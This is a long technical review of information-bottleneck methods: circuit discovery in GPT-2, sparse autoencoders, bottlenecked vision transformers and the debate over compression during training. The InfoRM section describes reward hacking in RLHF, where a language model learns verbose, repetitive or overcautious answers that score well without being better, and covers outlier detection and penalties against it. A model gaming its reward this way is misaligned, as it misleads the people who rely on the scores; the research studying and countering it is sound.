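The method makes sense if it is read simply as a fidelity loss plus a penalty for leaving components free of noise. The fidelity loss directly measures how far the masked output is from the original, and with the correct sum, the penalty is an upper bound on the information that passes through the mask. The tests of the finished circuits use patching, so they do not depend on either derivation.

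### Results on two tasks

The second task, Greater-Than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. The score is the total probability the model assigns to valid years minus the total it assigns to invalid ones.

Earlier work had identified circuits for both tasks in GPT-2 small, so Bian and colleagues could check whether IBCircuit found the same heads. They also measured how well circuits of different sizes did the task. The table shows how IBCircuit compared with the other methods.

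| Test | Indirect object | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the known heads | Better than the other methods | Worse than ACDC |
| Task score with few heads | Better | Worse than ACDC |
| Task score with many heads | Worse above 90 heads | About equal to ACDC above 70 heads |
| Task score with few edges | Better than ACDC and EAP | Better than ACDC and EAP |

The edge results are the strongest. On Greater-Than, even very small circuits scored above 50% and had a KL divergence from the full model below 0.15. On the indirect-object task, IBCircuit continued to outperform ACDC and EAP as the number of edges fell.

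Bian and colleagues' abstract is too strong in claiming "more faithful and minimal circuits" on both tasks, for both nodes and edges. On Greater-Than, IBCircuit matched ACDC only when the circuit contained about half of all heads. Bian and colleagues suggest that the task is harder to learn because it has many correct answers. This explanation is not very convincing, since the KL loss compares whole distributions and does not require a single correct answer.

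For circuits with more than 90 heads on the indirect object task, they note that the logit difference was still around 4 and that the KL divergence kept falling as the circuit grew. The second point matters more, because a circuit can score well on the task without closely matching the model. For example, a circuit could beat the full model on logit difference by leaving out heads that favour the wrong name, which would make it a worse description of the model. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark that scores task performance and match to the model separately, averaging each over many circuit sizes.

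Scores like these also depend on how researchers remove the rest of the network. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which such experiments vary, and finds that the faithfulness scores of three published circuits, including the indirect-object one, are highly sensitive to the details. IBCircuit trains with Gaussian noise and evaluates with activations from corrupted prompts, so it is at least not tested under its training conditions. But a different replacement for the removed activations might change the ranking of the methods.

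Bian and colleagues also trained versions with one part of the loss missing. Recovery of the indirect-object circuit was far worse without the KL term but only slightly worse without the information penalty, so most of the benefit on this test comes from matching the model's output.

On Greater-Than, they replaced the penalty with one based on the probability that each mask value is above zero. This did about as well for circuits of fewer than 20 heads and clearly worse for larger ones. The comparison between noise masks and masks that can switch components fully on or off is harder to interpret because the text is contradictory. According to one sentence, the on-off masks have the better task score above about 45 heads, but according to a later one, IBCircuit has the advantage there.

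The largest test was on indirect object identification in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Bian and colleagues kept between 30,000 and 70,000 of the model's 2,235,025 edges, or 1.3% to 3.1%. Over this range, IBCircuit had a better logit difference than EAP. They also call it comparable to EAP, presumably a slip for EAP-IG, an improved version of EAP that they also tested. The experiment shows that training masks on over two million edges is feasible, but not that the masks select the right edges, because the methods were compared by task score and not against a known circuit for this model.

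### When two components carry the same information

GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit includes backup name-mover heads, which contribute little while the main name movers are working but take over if a researcher disables the main ones. This makes the circuit a difficult test for any method that looks for the smallest set of components able to reproduce the output.

In a simpler hypothetical case, heads A and B both supply the correct name, and either is enough. If a method patches A first, the output doesn't change, so the method removes A. Patching B then makes the answer disappear, so the method keeps B. Testing them in the opposite order would keep A. In both cases the circuit reproduces the model's output and is as small as possible, but it leaves out a head that also supplies the answer.

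Chen, Zhu and colleagues call this arrangement an OR gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). In an AND gate, every incoming connection is necessary, and in an ADDER gate, each one contributes separately. They tested these groups of connections in GPT-2 small on the task of identifying indirect objects. Removing one connection from an OR gate barely changed the output, while removing two had a larger effect. Methods that use trained masks recovered OR gates only partly.

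If heads A and B carry the same bit, IBCircuit favors discarding one of them. It calculates a separate penalty for each head and adds them up, so it counts the shared bit twice, and each head also takes up a place in a circuit of limited size. Mutual information alone would not favor discarding either head, because T contains one bit whether it includes one or both.

Even then, the noise penalty may not favour keeping just one head. Suppose the standardised output of each head is 1 and the next layer adds them. Keeping A at λ = 0.9 and replacing B with noise gives a penalty of 3.19 bits. The sum has a signal of 0.9 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.00, nearly all of it from B. Setting both heads to λ = 0.5 gives a penalty of only 1.28 bits and preserves the answer better, with a signal of 1.0 and noise of 0.71. But if the researcher then keeps only the heads with the highest λ, both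 could fall below the cutoff, even though the model depends on at least one of them.

Backup heads complicate this further because they respond when other heads are damaged. Noise on the main name movers during training might activate the backups, and the mask could then keep the backups instead of the main heads. The circuit would give the right output using heads that the model hardly uses when it runs normally. Bian and colleagues report recovery only for the whole circuit, not for the backup heads separately, so their results do not show how often this happens.

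They do offer a guarantee about irrelevant components, based on Achille and Soatto's bound on nuisances, but it covers only components that are statistically independent of the output. A duplicate head carries information about the output, so the guarantee does not apply to it, and its absence from the circuit is not evidence that it is irrelevant.

One way to detect missing duplicates is to delete the circuit from the full model. If the model can still do the task, something outside the circuit can do it too. In the example, deleting B would leave A to supply the name. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* requires both that a circuit works on its own and that removing it disrupts the behaviour.

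Chen and colleagues instead combine two kinds of patching. The usual kind runs the original prompt and inserts corrupted activations, while the reverse kind runs the corrupted prompt and restores original activations. Reverse patching finds both A and B in an OR gate, because restoring either one is enough to bring back the answer. On its own, it would miss parts of an AND gate, where restoring a single connection has no effect. Connections found only by the usual search belong to AND gates, those found only by the reverse search belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. This comparison works properly only if the two searches keep a similar number of connections.

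The resulting circuit is larger, which may be unavoidable. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at the same time.

### Sparse autoencoders as an alternative

One attention head may respond to several unrelated things, so *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) builds circuits from features that are easier to interpret instead of whole heads. Researchers commonly find such features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder gives each direction a strength, usually zero, and its decoder adds up the directions with nonzero strength.

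There are two ways to train one. The standard method minimises

squared reconstruction error + sparsity penalty,

so the decoder's output should be close to the original activation. End-to-end training puts the decoder's output back into the model, runs the remaining layers and minimises

KL[original output ‖ output with the reconstruction] + sparsity penalty.

End-to-end training is closer to an information bottleneck for explaining the model, because its relevance target is the model's output and the first term of its loss is the same as IBCircuit's. In standard reconstruction training, the target is in effect the activation itself, so information can count as relevant even if no later layer uses it. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, one with a variance of 100 that the later layers ignore and one with a variance of 1 that determines the output. If the autoencoder has room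 for only one, end-to-end training will keep the second, but reconstruction training will keep the first, because dropping it would cause an average squared error of 100 instead of 1.

A sparsity penalty does not limit information the way a bottleneck does. With a dictionary of 16,384 directions, the choice of which 50 are active can carry up to 486 bits, before counting their strengths. The strengths are noiseless real numbers, so in principle they can carry unlimited information. Adding noise to the strengths and penalising their KL divergence from a fixed prior, as Alemi and colleagues do, would turn an end-to-end autoencoder into a variational bottleneck.

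End-to-end training also has a weakness that IBCircuit's masks avoid. A trained encoder can do its own computation. An encoder at an early layer might compute an answer that the model normally reaches much later and pass it forward in a form that produces the right output. The dictionary would then contain features that the original model does not have at that layer. Also requiring later layers' activations to match makes this harder. Reconstruction training is less prone to this problem because the decoder has to reproduce the activation that the later layers normally receive.

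## Training networks with a bottleneck already inside

Most of the methods so far compress a network after training. One can also build the bottleneck in from the start, so that the network learns its task under a penalty on information. The penalty then shapes the weights and may make the network easier to explain or less reliant on irrelevant details. In all the methods below, a larger β means the network keeps less information.

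### A bottleneck on every input feature

A single bottleneck on the whole input limits how much information gets through, but it does not show which parts of the input that information came from, because the compressed representation T can be any function of the input. If the input determines the target, T can be just a noisy copy of the target. *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems* (Murphy and Bassett, 2022) avoids both problems by compressing each input feature separately, before the network can combine them.

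Each feature Xᵢ has its own small encoder, which outputs a Gaussian distribution for a code Tᵢ. A second network, which can be as complex as one likes, predicts Y from all the codes together. Training minimises

β × (sum over features of KL[p(tᵢ|xᵢ) ‖ r(tᵢ)]) − average of log q(y|t₁, t₂, …).

These are the usual variational bounds, with one compression term per feature. Each encoder receives only one feature, so no code can contain an answer that depends on several features. Each KL term is an upper bound on the average amount of information the network can use from that feature.

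Murphy and Bassett trace the trade-off in a single training run by starting with a very small β and raising it gradually. They first tried this on a logic circuit with ten binary inputs and one binary output. The method discarded two inputs first, and the last one left was the input that reaches the output through the fewest gates. The circuit was small enough that they could calculate how much every subset of inputs reveals about the output. Each subset the method selected was the most informative of its size.

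Murphy and Bassett applied the method to tabular data in a second paper, *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information* (2022). One dataset, Bikeshare, has 12 descriptors of the date, time and weather, which the network uses to predict how many bikes people rent. Because the target is a number, they measured prediction by squared error instead of cross-entropy. The table shows which distinctions the codes contained as the total information increased.

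| Total information | Distinctions in the codes |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | Commuting times, the middle of the night and the rest of the day; to some extent, hot from cold |
| 4 bits | Also working days from other days, and the evening commute from the morning one |
| 8 to 16 bits | Almost everything about the hour; finer differences in temperature; winter from the warmer seasons |

With 4 bits of information, the Distributed Information Bottleneck predicted about as well as two additive models, which had root-mean-square errors of 99.9 and 100.7 bikes. An additive model can give each feature a complicated effect but can only add the effects together, so it cannot represent a morning peak that occurs only on working days. The Distributed Information Bottleneck can represent such interactions, and the 4 bits it used are fewer than it takes to specify the hour exactly (4.6 bits if all 24 are equally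 common). With almost no penalty on information, its error fell to 38.0. The best of the other methods reached 36.2, and LassoNet, which includes or excludes whole features, reached 46.0.

Murphy and Bassett measure how much the codes for each pair of feature values overlap, which shows which values the network can tell apart. Their measure, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. For two Gaussians with the same spread, it is 0.61 if the means are two standard deviations apart and 0.01 if they are six apart. One bit of information can therefore come from many partial distinctions instead of a single yes-or-no distinction. For instance, the code for the day of the week mainly distinguished weekdays from the weekend, but the codes for some pairs of days overlapped only partly.

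They warn that these overlaps are easy to over-interpret. The overlaps show that the network can distinguish cold hours from hot ones, but not whether cold weather raises or lowers its prediction. The order in which features enter can also mislead. Season entered late in the Bikeshare results, perhaps because the apparent temperature already carries much of the same information. The penalty adds up the information from each feature separately, so it counts twice any information that two features share, just as IBCircuit does with duplicate attention heads.

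### Limiting what attention can write

Training can apply the same kind of penalty to the connections inside a network. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and keeps a running vector for each patch, called its residual stream. Patches exchange information only through attention heads, which add their results to these vectors.

In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) put a bottleneck after every attention head in a small vision transformer with 12 layers of 3 heads each. An encoder compresses each head's output for a patch into a noisy Gaussian code, and a decoder expands the code into a vector of the original size before it reaches the patch's residual stream. The loss is the usual classification loss plus β times the KL divergence of each code's distribution from a standard normal prior, summed over all heads and patches.

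When β is so large that every code is pure noise, no information passes between patches. The network still classifies the image by averaging the patches' final vectors, so each patch in effect contributes independently to the result. Murphy trained networks on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with settings ranging from this extreme to unrestricted attention. The three middle accuracies in the table are approximate, calculated from the gains he reports.

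| Information that attention writes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (attention removed) | 69.2% |
| About 0.1 nats per patch | 70–71% |
| About 1 nat per patch | 72–73% |
| Bottlenecks in place, no penalty (β = 0) | 77% |
| Unmodified transformer | 78.2% |

Attention contributes only nine percentage points, and the first one or two require very little communication. An image has 196 patches, so 0.1 nats per patch is about 28 bits for the whole image. Over much of the range, accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the information, so each further gain of the same size requires several times as much information. These figures are upper bounds, so the true amount of communication may be lower. A head can also attend to the patch it is writing to, in which case the penalty counts information that the patch already had.

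The votes of an image's patches also agree more as β falls. Without attention, the votes within a single image are often spread across more than 50 classes.

The number of active heads depends strongly on β. Murphy counts a head as active if it writes more than 0.01 nats to at least one patch in the validation images. By this standard, one head was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, fourteen at β = 1, and all 36 at β = 0.01. The single active head at β = 10 was in the last layer, and 99% of patches received less than 0.5 nats from it.

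That head used only one dimension of its code, so Murphy could read its output as a single positive or negative number. Patches with strongly negative values seemed to belong to repeated patterns. To test this, he took 1,024 random patches and pasted copies of each into 4, 16 or 64 other places in an image. More copies lowered the head's output further. All three networks he trained at β = 10 from different random starting points had a head that seemed to respond to repetition.

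The first information worth transmitting therefore appears to be whether similar patches occur elsewhere in the image. The pasting experiment is better evidence for this than the example images alone, because it deliberately changes how often a patch repeats. However, 64 copies cover a third of the image, so part of the shift could come from what they hide.

### What the penalty costs

Building in a bottleneck usually reduces accuracy. The vision transformer lost about one point from the extra encoders and decoders alone, and more as β increased. The Distributed Information Bottleneck had the lowest error of six methods at predicting wine quality, but on one set of hospital records its area under the ROC curve was 80.2%, compared with 82.8% for the best method.

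The amount of computation needed for training differs more. A full sweep of β on Bikeshare takes a couple of minutes on one graphics card, because a single run covers every level of compression. Murphy had to train a separate transformer for each value of β, each with 1,000 passes through the data, and he acknowledges that this takes a lot of computation.

A more basic objection is that the explanation applies to the constrained network, not to the one people would otherwise have used. Finding a head that detects repetition at β = 10 does not show that an ordinary vision transformer has one. Murphy measured how similarly two heads treat the same set of patches. The repetition heads from the three β = 10 networks agreed closely, and partly similar heads appeared at β = 4 and β = 1. But when he compared all four active heads at β = 4 with the fourteen at β = 1, he found few strong matches.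 If loosening the penalty from β = 4 to β = 1 already changes most of the heads, removing it may change them further.

Murphy defends the approach by arguing that bottlenecks added after training have a faithfulness problem of their own. They add noise that was absent during training, so the network's response may not reflect how it normally works. GPT-2's backup heads illustrate this risk. A network trained with the bottlenecks in place runs under the same conditions during analysis as it did during training. Murphy also presents the constrained networks as a way to study how communication between patches develops, with each network being a stable object that has few active parts.

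This is a good reply if people actually use the constrained network. It is weaker if that network only stands in for another one, because someone must then show that the two work alike. Similar outputs would not show this, since Murphy's networks gave similar predictions for most images with or without attention. He also concedes that a wide gap remains between networks simple enough to interpret and those that approach full accuracy.

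### Reward models with a bottleneck

The objection does not arise when the purpose of the bottleneck is to improve the network that goes into use. One example is the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

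probability of preferring answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers. If it is trained for too long, it may produce answers that score well but are no better, or even worse, for instance because they are long and repetitive. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

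Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to prevent it by adding a bottleneck to the reward model. A language model reads the prompt and answer and outputs a Gaussian distribution for a code T, and a small network computes the score from T. Training minimises

−log(predicted probability of the human choice) + β × (KL for the chosen answer + KL for the rejected answer).

The target Y is the recorded human choice. The stated aim is to penalise only the irrelevant information, I(X;T|Y), but in practice the penalty is on I(X;T), which is always at least as large. Details of the answer that don't help predict the choice should then disappear from the code, so the language model can't exploit them later. A code of 128 numbers and a β of 0.1 worked best in the experiments.

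In the InfoRM simulations, a larger reward model replaced the human judge, and its score was treated as the true score against which the learned score was compared. Some runs also reversed 25% of the preference labels. With a standard reward model, the learned score kept rising while the true score fell, whereas both kept rising with InfoRM.

They then trained reward models on real human preferences and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting chatbots. On questions that tested helpfulness, the InfoRM chatbot won 54.5% of comparisons with the standard version and lost 12.0%. On summaries of Reddit posts, it won 70.4% and lost 11.6%. Its lead was smaller over WARM, a method that averages the weights of several reward models. Against WARM on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it won 30.3% and lost 29.2%.

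The bottleneck did not noticeably reduce the reward model's accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a 2025 follow-up by mostly the same team, tested reward models built on four language models. On comparisons like those in the training data, InfoRM and the standard version were usually within half a point of each other. InfoRM did better on all four benchmarks from other sources. For example, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with Llama2-7B and from 77.3% to 78.5% with the stronger Qwen2.5-7B. Compression similarly helped Li and Eisner's parsers.

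### Outliers as a warning sign

The compressed codes may also help to detect over-optimisation. Miao and colleagues noticed that hacked answers tend to have codes far from those of the answers that the language model gave before reinforcement learning. The 2025 paper measures this with the Mahalanobis distance,

D(t) = √[(t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ)],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier codes. This is a distance in standard deviations that also takes account of correlations between dimensions. Suppose a code has two independent dimensions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first gives a distance of only 0.5, but the same shift in the second gives a distance of 5.

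If the earlier codes are roughly Gaussian, D² follows a known distribution, so one can calculate how unusual each new answer is. The method flags an answer if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would lie as far out. The share of flagged answers remained low during training with InfoRM. With a standard reward model, it stayed low at first and then rose sharply, and an engineer could use that rise to decide when to stop training.

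The follow-up also uses the distance D as a penalty during reinforcement learning, so the language model maximises the score minus γ times D. The usual alternative is a KL penalty, which keeps the language model's token probabilities close to their earlier values. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged that InfoRM won or lost against a standard reward model with that KL penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

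| Language model | Helpfulness: InfoRM | Harmlessness: InfoRM | Harmlessness: InfoRM with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% / 9.1% | 37.6% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% / 14.7% | 29.7% / 37.8% | 33.9% / 27.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1% / 12.1% | 25.1% / 27.3% | 42.1% / 18.8% |

The bottleneck alone does very well on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it loses more often than it wins with two of the four models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports that some reward hacking remained on harmlessness questions. Adding the distance penalty gives InfoRM the advantage with all four models.

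The evidence for the warning sign depends heavily on GPT-4, which labelled answers as hacked using a list of known symptoms (excessive caution, missing the point, and verbose or repetitive text). GPT-4 also judged the comparisons behind the win rates. The distance measures only how much an answer differs from earlier ones, so an answer that is better in a new way could also be an outlier, and a hack that stays within the normal range would go unnoticed.

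The outliers also complicate the claim that the bottleneck filters out irrelevant features. If verbose and overcautious answers have unusual codes, the codes must still contain some information that distinguishes those answers. A feature completely absent from the code could not produce an outlier, even if the language model had learned to exploit that feature under a different reward model.

### Spurious features that predict the labels

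Length is the main example of a feature InfoRM is meant to remove. People often prefer detailed answers, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Language models trained with InfoRM gave considerably shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model, and the distance penalty shortened them further. Miao and colleagues take the shorter answers as evidence that the bottleneck filters out information irrelevant to human preference. They also report fewer refusals of harmless requests.

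However, they define spurious features as ones that correlate with the preference labels but are irrelevant to what people actually prefer. The bottleneck is trained to keep information that predicts the labels, so these features count as relevant, and Achille and Soatto's guarantee about nuisances does not apply.

For example, suppose that when two answers are equally good, annotators choose the longer one 70% of the time. One bit recording which answer is longer carries 0.119 bits of information about the label. In the basic objective, this bit is worth keeping whenever β is below 0.119, and a noisy version is worth keeping up to a β of 0.16. These thresholds do not apply exactly to InfoRM's loss, which penalises a separate code for each answer. A larger β might remove length, but it would also remove any genuine sign of quality that predicts the labels as weakly as length does.

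More compression would not separate length from accuracy in a reward model either. A minimal sufficient code holds only what the prediction needs, which here is the score itself, and the score adds the bonus for length and the bonus for accuracy together.

The bottleneck can still sometimes reduce the reliance on length. Length may predict the labels only because longer answers contain more useful detail. Once the code records that detail, length adds no information about the labels, and dropping it lowers the penalty. The bottleneck may also prevent the reward model from learning chance patterns in the training data. Either effect could explain the shorter answers, but neither would remove a consistent bias among the annotators. The simulations do not test for such a bias, because they reversed labels at random and treated the larger reward model's preferences as correct, including any preference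 for length.

A more direct test would add sentences that carry no information to an answer and check whether its score rises. Other researchers target known biases explicitly. One method gives the reward model two outputs to separate length from preference, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes another way to reduce reliance on length and style. If annotators consistently favour longer answers, their labels alone can't separate length from quality. Separating them also requires something else, such as pairs of answers matched for length or a researcher's decision that length should not count.

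## Do small networks discard irrelevant information during training?

The vision transformers and reward models above keep less information because their training penalises them for keeping it. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby claimed that ordinary networks discard information without such a penalty. Tishby had co-written the 1999 paper on the bottleneck. They said that standard training first fits the labels and then slowly discards details of the input that aren't needed to predict them. They thought this second step explained why large networks generalise, meaning they predict well on examples outside their training data.

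### The 2017 experiment

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked each layer of very small networks during training as a point on the information plane, a plot with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. A layer's point moves up as the layer gains information about the label and left as it discards information about the input.

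The input was a pattern of 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. The label was 0 or 1 and depended only on features of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. The 4,096 possible patterns fall into 64 groups whose members are rotations of one another, so a layer needs at most 6 bits of information about the input to predict the label. The remaining information describes the pattern's orientation and is irrelevant. The labels were slightly random, so the mutual information between input and label, I(X;Y), was about 0.99 bits.

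The networks had up to seven layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. Their units used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, usually on 85% of the patterns and with no explicit penalty on complexity. They estimated the mutual information by dividing each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and running all 4,096 patterns through the network.

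For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. For most of the remaining 10,000 or so epochs, the estimate of I(X;T) slowly fell. The 50 networks followed very similar paths.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which computes each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, different batches mostly produce similar changes. Once the training error is small, the differences between batches become larger than the average change, and the weights move almost at random while the error stays low. They argued that this random movement removes details of the input that aren't needed to predict the label. The switch from steady to random changes came after about 350 epochs, at the same time as the turn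 in the information plane.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's strongest claim was that deep networks learn approximately minimal sufficient representations without being explicitly trained to. The trained layers lay on or very close to the theoretical limit for the trade-off between I(X;T) and I(T;Y). They believed compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting", and wrote that it could explain the success of deep learning if the findings held for networks in general. They also used compression to explain why depth helps. A network with one hidden layer still had not learned the task well after 10,000 epochs, while one with six hidden layers had all the relevant information at its output within 400.

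Even in the original experiment, compression went with better generalisation only when there was enough training data. When the researchers trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed the resulting overfitting largely to compression.

### The same experiment with ReLU units

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) ran the original code and reproduced both phases. They then replaced tanh with the more widely used ReLU, which has no upper limit. In every ReLU layer, the estimate of I(X;T) rose throughout training, and the network still generalised well. Larger networks trained on MNIST digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU.

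They traced the difference to the flat ends of the tanh curve, using a model with a single hidden neuron. The neuron outputs tanh(wX), where w is its weight and the input X has a standard normal distribution. With 30 bins, the estimated information rises from 2.64 bits at w = 0.1 to 4.88 bits at w = 1, because a larger weight spreads the outputs over more bins. It then drops to 2.04 bits at w = 10 and 1.15 bits at w = 100, because most outputs fall in the two bins next to −1 and 1. A neuron whose weight grows during training would therefore appear to gain and then lose information about its input, although every value of X still gives a different output. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported that their networks' weights grew considerably. With a ReLU neuron, a larger weight keeps spreading the positive outputs over more bins.

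Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in training causes the compression. They removed the randomness by training tanh networks on the full dataset at every step, and the networks compressed about as much as before. They objected to the theory behind the claim too. I(X;T) measures how well one can identify the input from the activations of a single network with known weights. Random changes to the weights during training might make the final weights hard to predict from one run to the next, but that doesn't imply that the input is hard to identify from the activations.

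The experiments also did not support a link between compression and generalisation. A tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns overfitted even though it compressed. Two networks with linear units did not compress, and one generalised well while the other overfitted badly.

"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" (Saxe et al., 2018) reports an experiment on a linear network with 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the target and 70 were pure noise. The network's total information about the input, I(X;T), rose during training, but its information about the 70 noise inputs rose briefly and then fell. The fall happened while the network was learning from the useful inputs, not in a later phase. A network can therefore suppress irrelevant information while I(X;T) increases, and a plot of I(X;T) alone would not show this.

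In a linear network with continuous inputs, the mutual information between the input and the hidden activations, I(X;T), is infinite, so Saxe and colleagues calculated it as if each hidden unit had added noise with a standard deviation of 1. The useless inputs' effect on the activations became small relative to that noise. The real network had no noise, so its exact activations could still contain information about those inputs.

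### The argument over estimators

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the public reviewing site OpenReview while the critical paper was still under review. In a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", they accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with two further estimators, one that treats each activation as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud and one that uses distances between neighbouring points. Neither estimator showed the two phases with ReLU. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount this exchange in *Information Bottleneck*.

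Other studies of ReLU networks had mixed results. Noshad and colleagues (2019) tested the ReLU counterexample with a new estimator and saw both phases. Chelombiev and colleagues (2019), who adjusted the bins to each layer and epoch, found compression in some ReLU networks, depending on the random starting weights, but not on average. Compression did appear when they added weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites Gabrié and colleagues (2019) as evidence that ReLU networks can compress when the task includes clearly irrelevant information.

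The complaint about estimators was reasonable, but it also applied to the original results. I(X;T) in a deterministic network is usually infinite or the same at every layer, so neither side had a meaningful true value to estimate.

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the problem by making the rounding part of the network. Each activation could take only a limited number of values during both training and measurement, so later layers received exactly the values used to calculate mutual information. On the 12-bit task, they could also run every possible input through the network, which gave I(X;T) exactly.

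The results partly supported each side. Only the last hidden layer compressed with tanh, and no hidden layer did with ReLU. The output layer compressed in both cases, as expected, because a network that becomes confident about two classes gives fewer different outputs. The compression in the 2017 experiment was therefore not purely a product of binning, but not all trained networks show it. Networks with many neurons per layer showed no compression because even coarse rounding lost no information.

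### Clustering

Goldfeld et al. (2019) added Gaussian noise to the output of every neuron during both training and measurement. This also makes I(X;T) finite, and it lets the value fall when the activations for different inputs move closer together. Suppose two inputs are equally likely and their activations lie four noise standard deviations apart. The noisy activation then holds 0.91 bits about which input produced it. If training moves the two activations to two standard deviations apart, the noisy activation holds only 0.49 bits, and later layers can no longer reliably distinguish the inputs. In a deterministic network, the same movement could lower a binned estimate of I(X;T) but not I(X;T) itself.

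The group found that I(X;T) fell when activations gathered into clusters, typically with inputs of the same class close together. Geiger's review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reports several results that do not fit a simple two-phase account. In one noisy tanh network, I(X;T) rose and fell several times. A penalty that kept the weight vectors at right angles and equal in length prevented compression. In one case, the network classified almost perfectly without forming clusters.

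Geiger compared 20 studies of the information plane. Six observed compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. One of the five was by Shwartz-Ziv and Alexander Alemi, who studied collections of infinitely wide networks. Shwartz-Ziv included both that paper and his 2017 paper in his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

Geiger argues that many of the disagreements are only apparent, because different estimators measure different things even when their plots have the same axis labels. For example, networks with ReLU units often show no compression with fixed bins because their activations spread out during training. Weight decay keeps the activations small, so more of them share a bin and the estimate falls. The order of the layers in the plot can also depend on their width, because a wider layer has more possible combinations of bins. In one network,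 the estimate was higher for the fourth layer, which had 12 units, than for the third, which had 2, although the fourth layer was computed entirely from the third.

Geiger attributes most of the compression in these plots to activations moving closer together or clustering. He also finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. In convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, the early layers seem to give every image in the dataset its own activation throughout training. Since these networks classify very well, Geiger concludes that a representation need not be minimal for a network to generalise.

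He still sees some value in the plots. In most studies the estimate of I(T;Y) rises as the network learns the labels, although this too may only reflect the classes moving apart. In several, the estimate on held-out data later falls as the network overfits. A researcher who knows how the estimator works can also use the horizontal axis to follow how the classes separate. In networks with binary activations, by contrast, I(X;T) is finite and any fall in it is a true loss of information.

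### A test with binary networks

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) tested such networks on a much larger scale. Each neuron in the layers studied outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. Later layers receive only these zeros and ones, so they process two inputs identically if both produce the same pattern. The weights remain real numbers.

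Because the pattern depends only on the input, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the patterns. A layer of d binary neurons has k = 2^d possible patterns, and Nothnagel and Geiger use a result from statistics that a reliable estimate of this entropy needs roughly (k/log₂ k)² samples. That is about 330 samples for 7 neurons, 1,000 for 8 and 10,500 for 10. They therefore limit layers to 7 neurons for a dataset of about 800 samples and to 10 for one of 10,000.

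Beyond these limits, the estimates are predictably too low. For neurons that output independent fair bits, counting the patterns in 1,000 samples gives an average estimate of about 6.9 bits for 7 neurons, close to the true value of 7, but about 9.2 bits instead of 10 for 10 neurons. For 20 neurons, the estimate is just under 10 bits instead of 20, because it cannot exceed the log₂ N limit described earlier. An earlier study of binary networks used layers of 20 neurons on MNIST, and the same rule requires almost 3 billion samples for layers of that size.

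Nothnagel and Geiger make the same objection to Lorenzen and colleagues, since a layer of 8 neurons with 8-bit activations would need about 10³⁵ samples. The objection is partly valid for MNIST, where the images are a sample from a much larger population. It does not apply to the 12-bit task, because Lorenzen and colleagues used all 4,096 inputs. Nothnagel and Geiger could also have used them all, but they estimated the information from a validation set of about 800 patterns, which is why their limit for that task is as low as 7 neurons.

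They trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 set-ups, for 3,000 epochs each. The four datasets were the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). All but the 12-bit task have ten classes. The networks differed in design and in the strength of weight decay. They nearly always measured only layers small enough for a reliable estimate.

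The compression factor is the highest value of I(X;T) during training minus the average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest value. A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 4 has a compression factor of 50%. The factor was at least 25% in a large majority of the experiments. More weight decay tended to increase the factor, most clearly on the 12-bit task and CIFAR-10.

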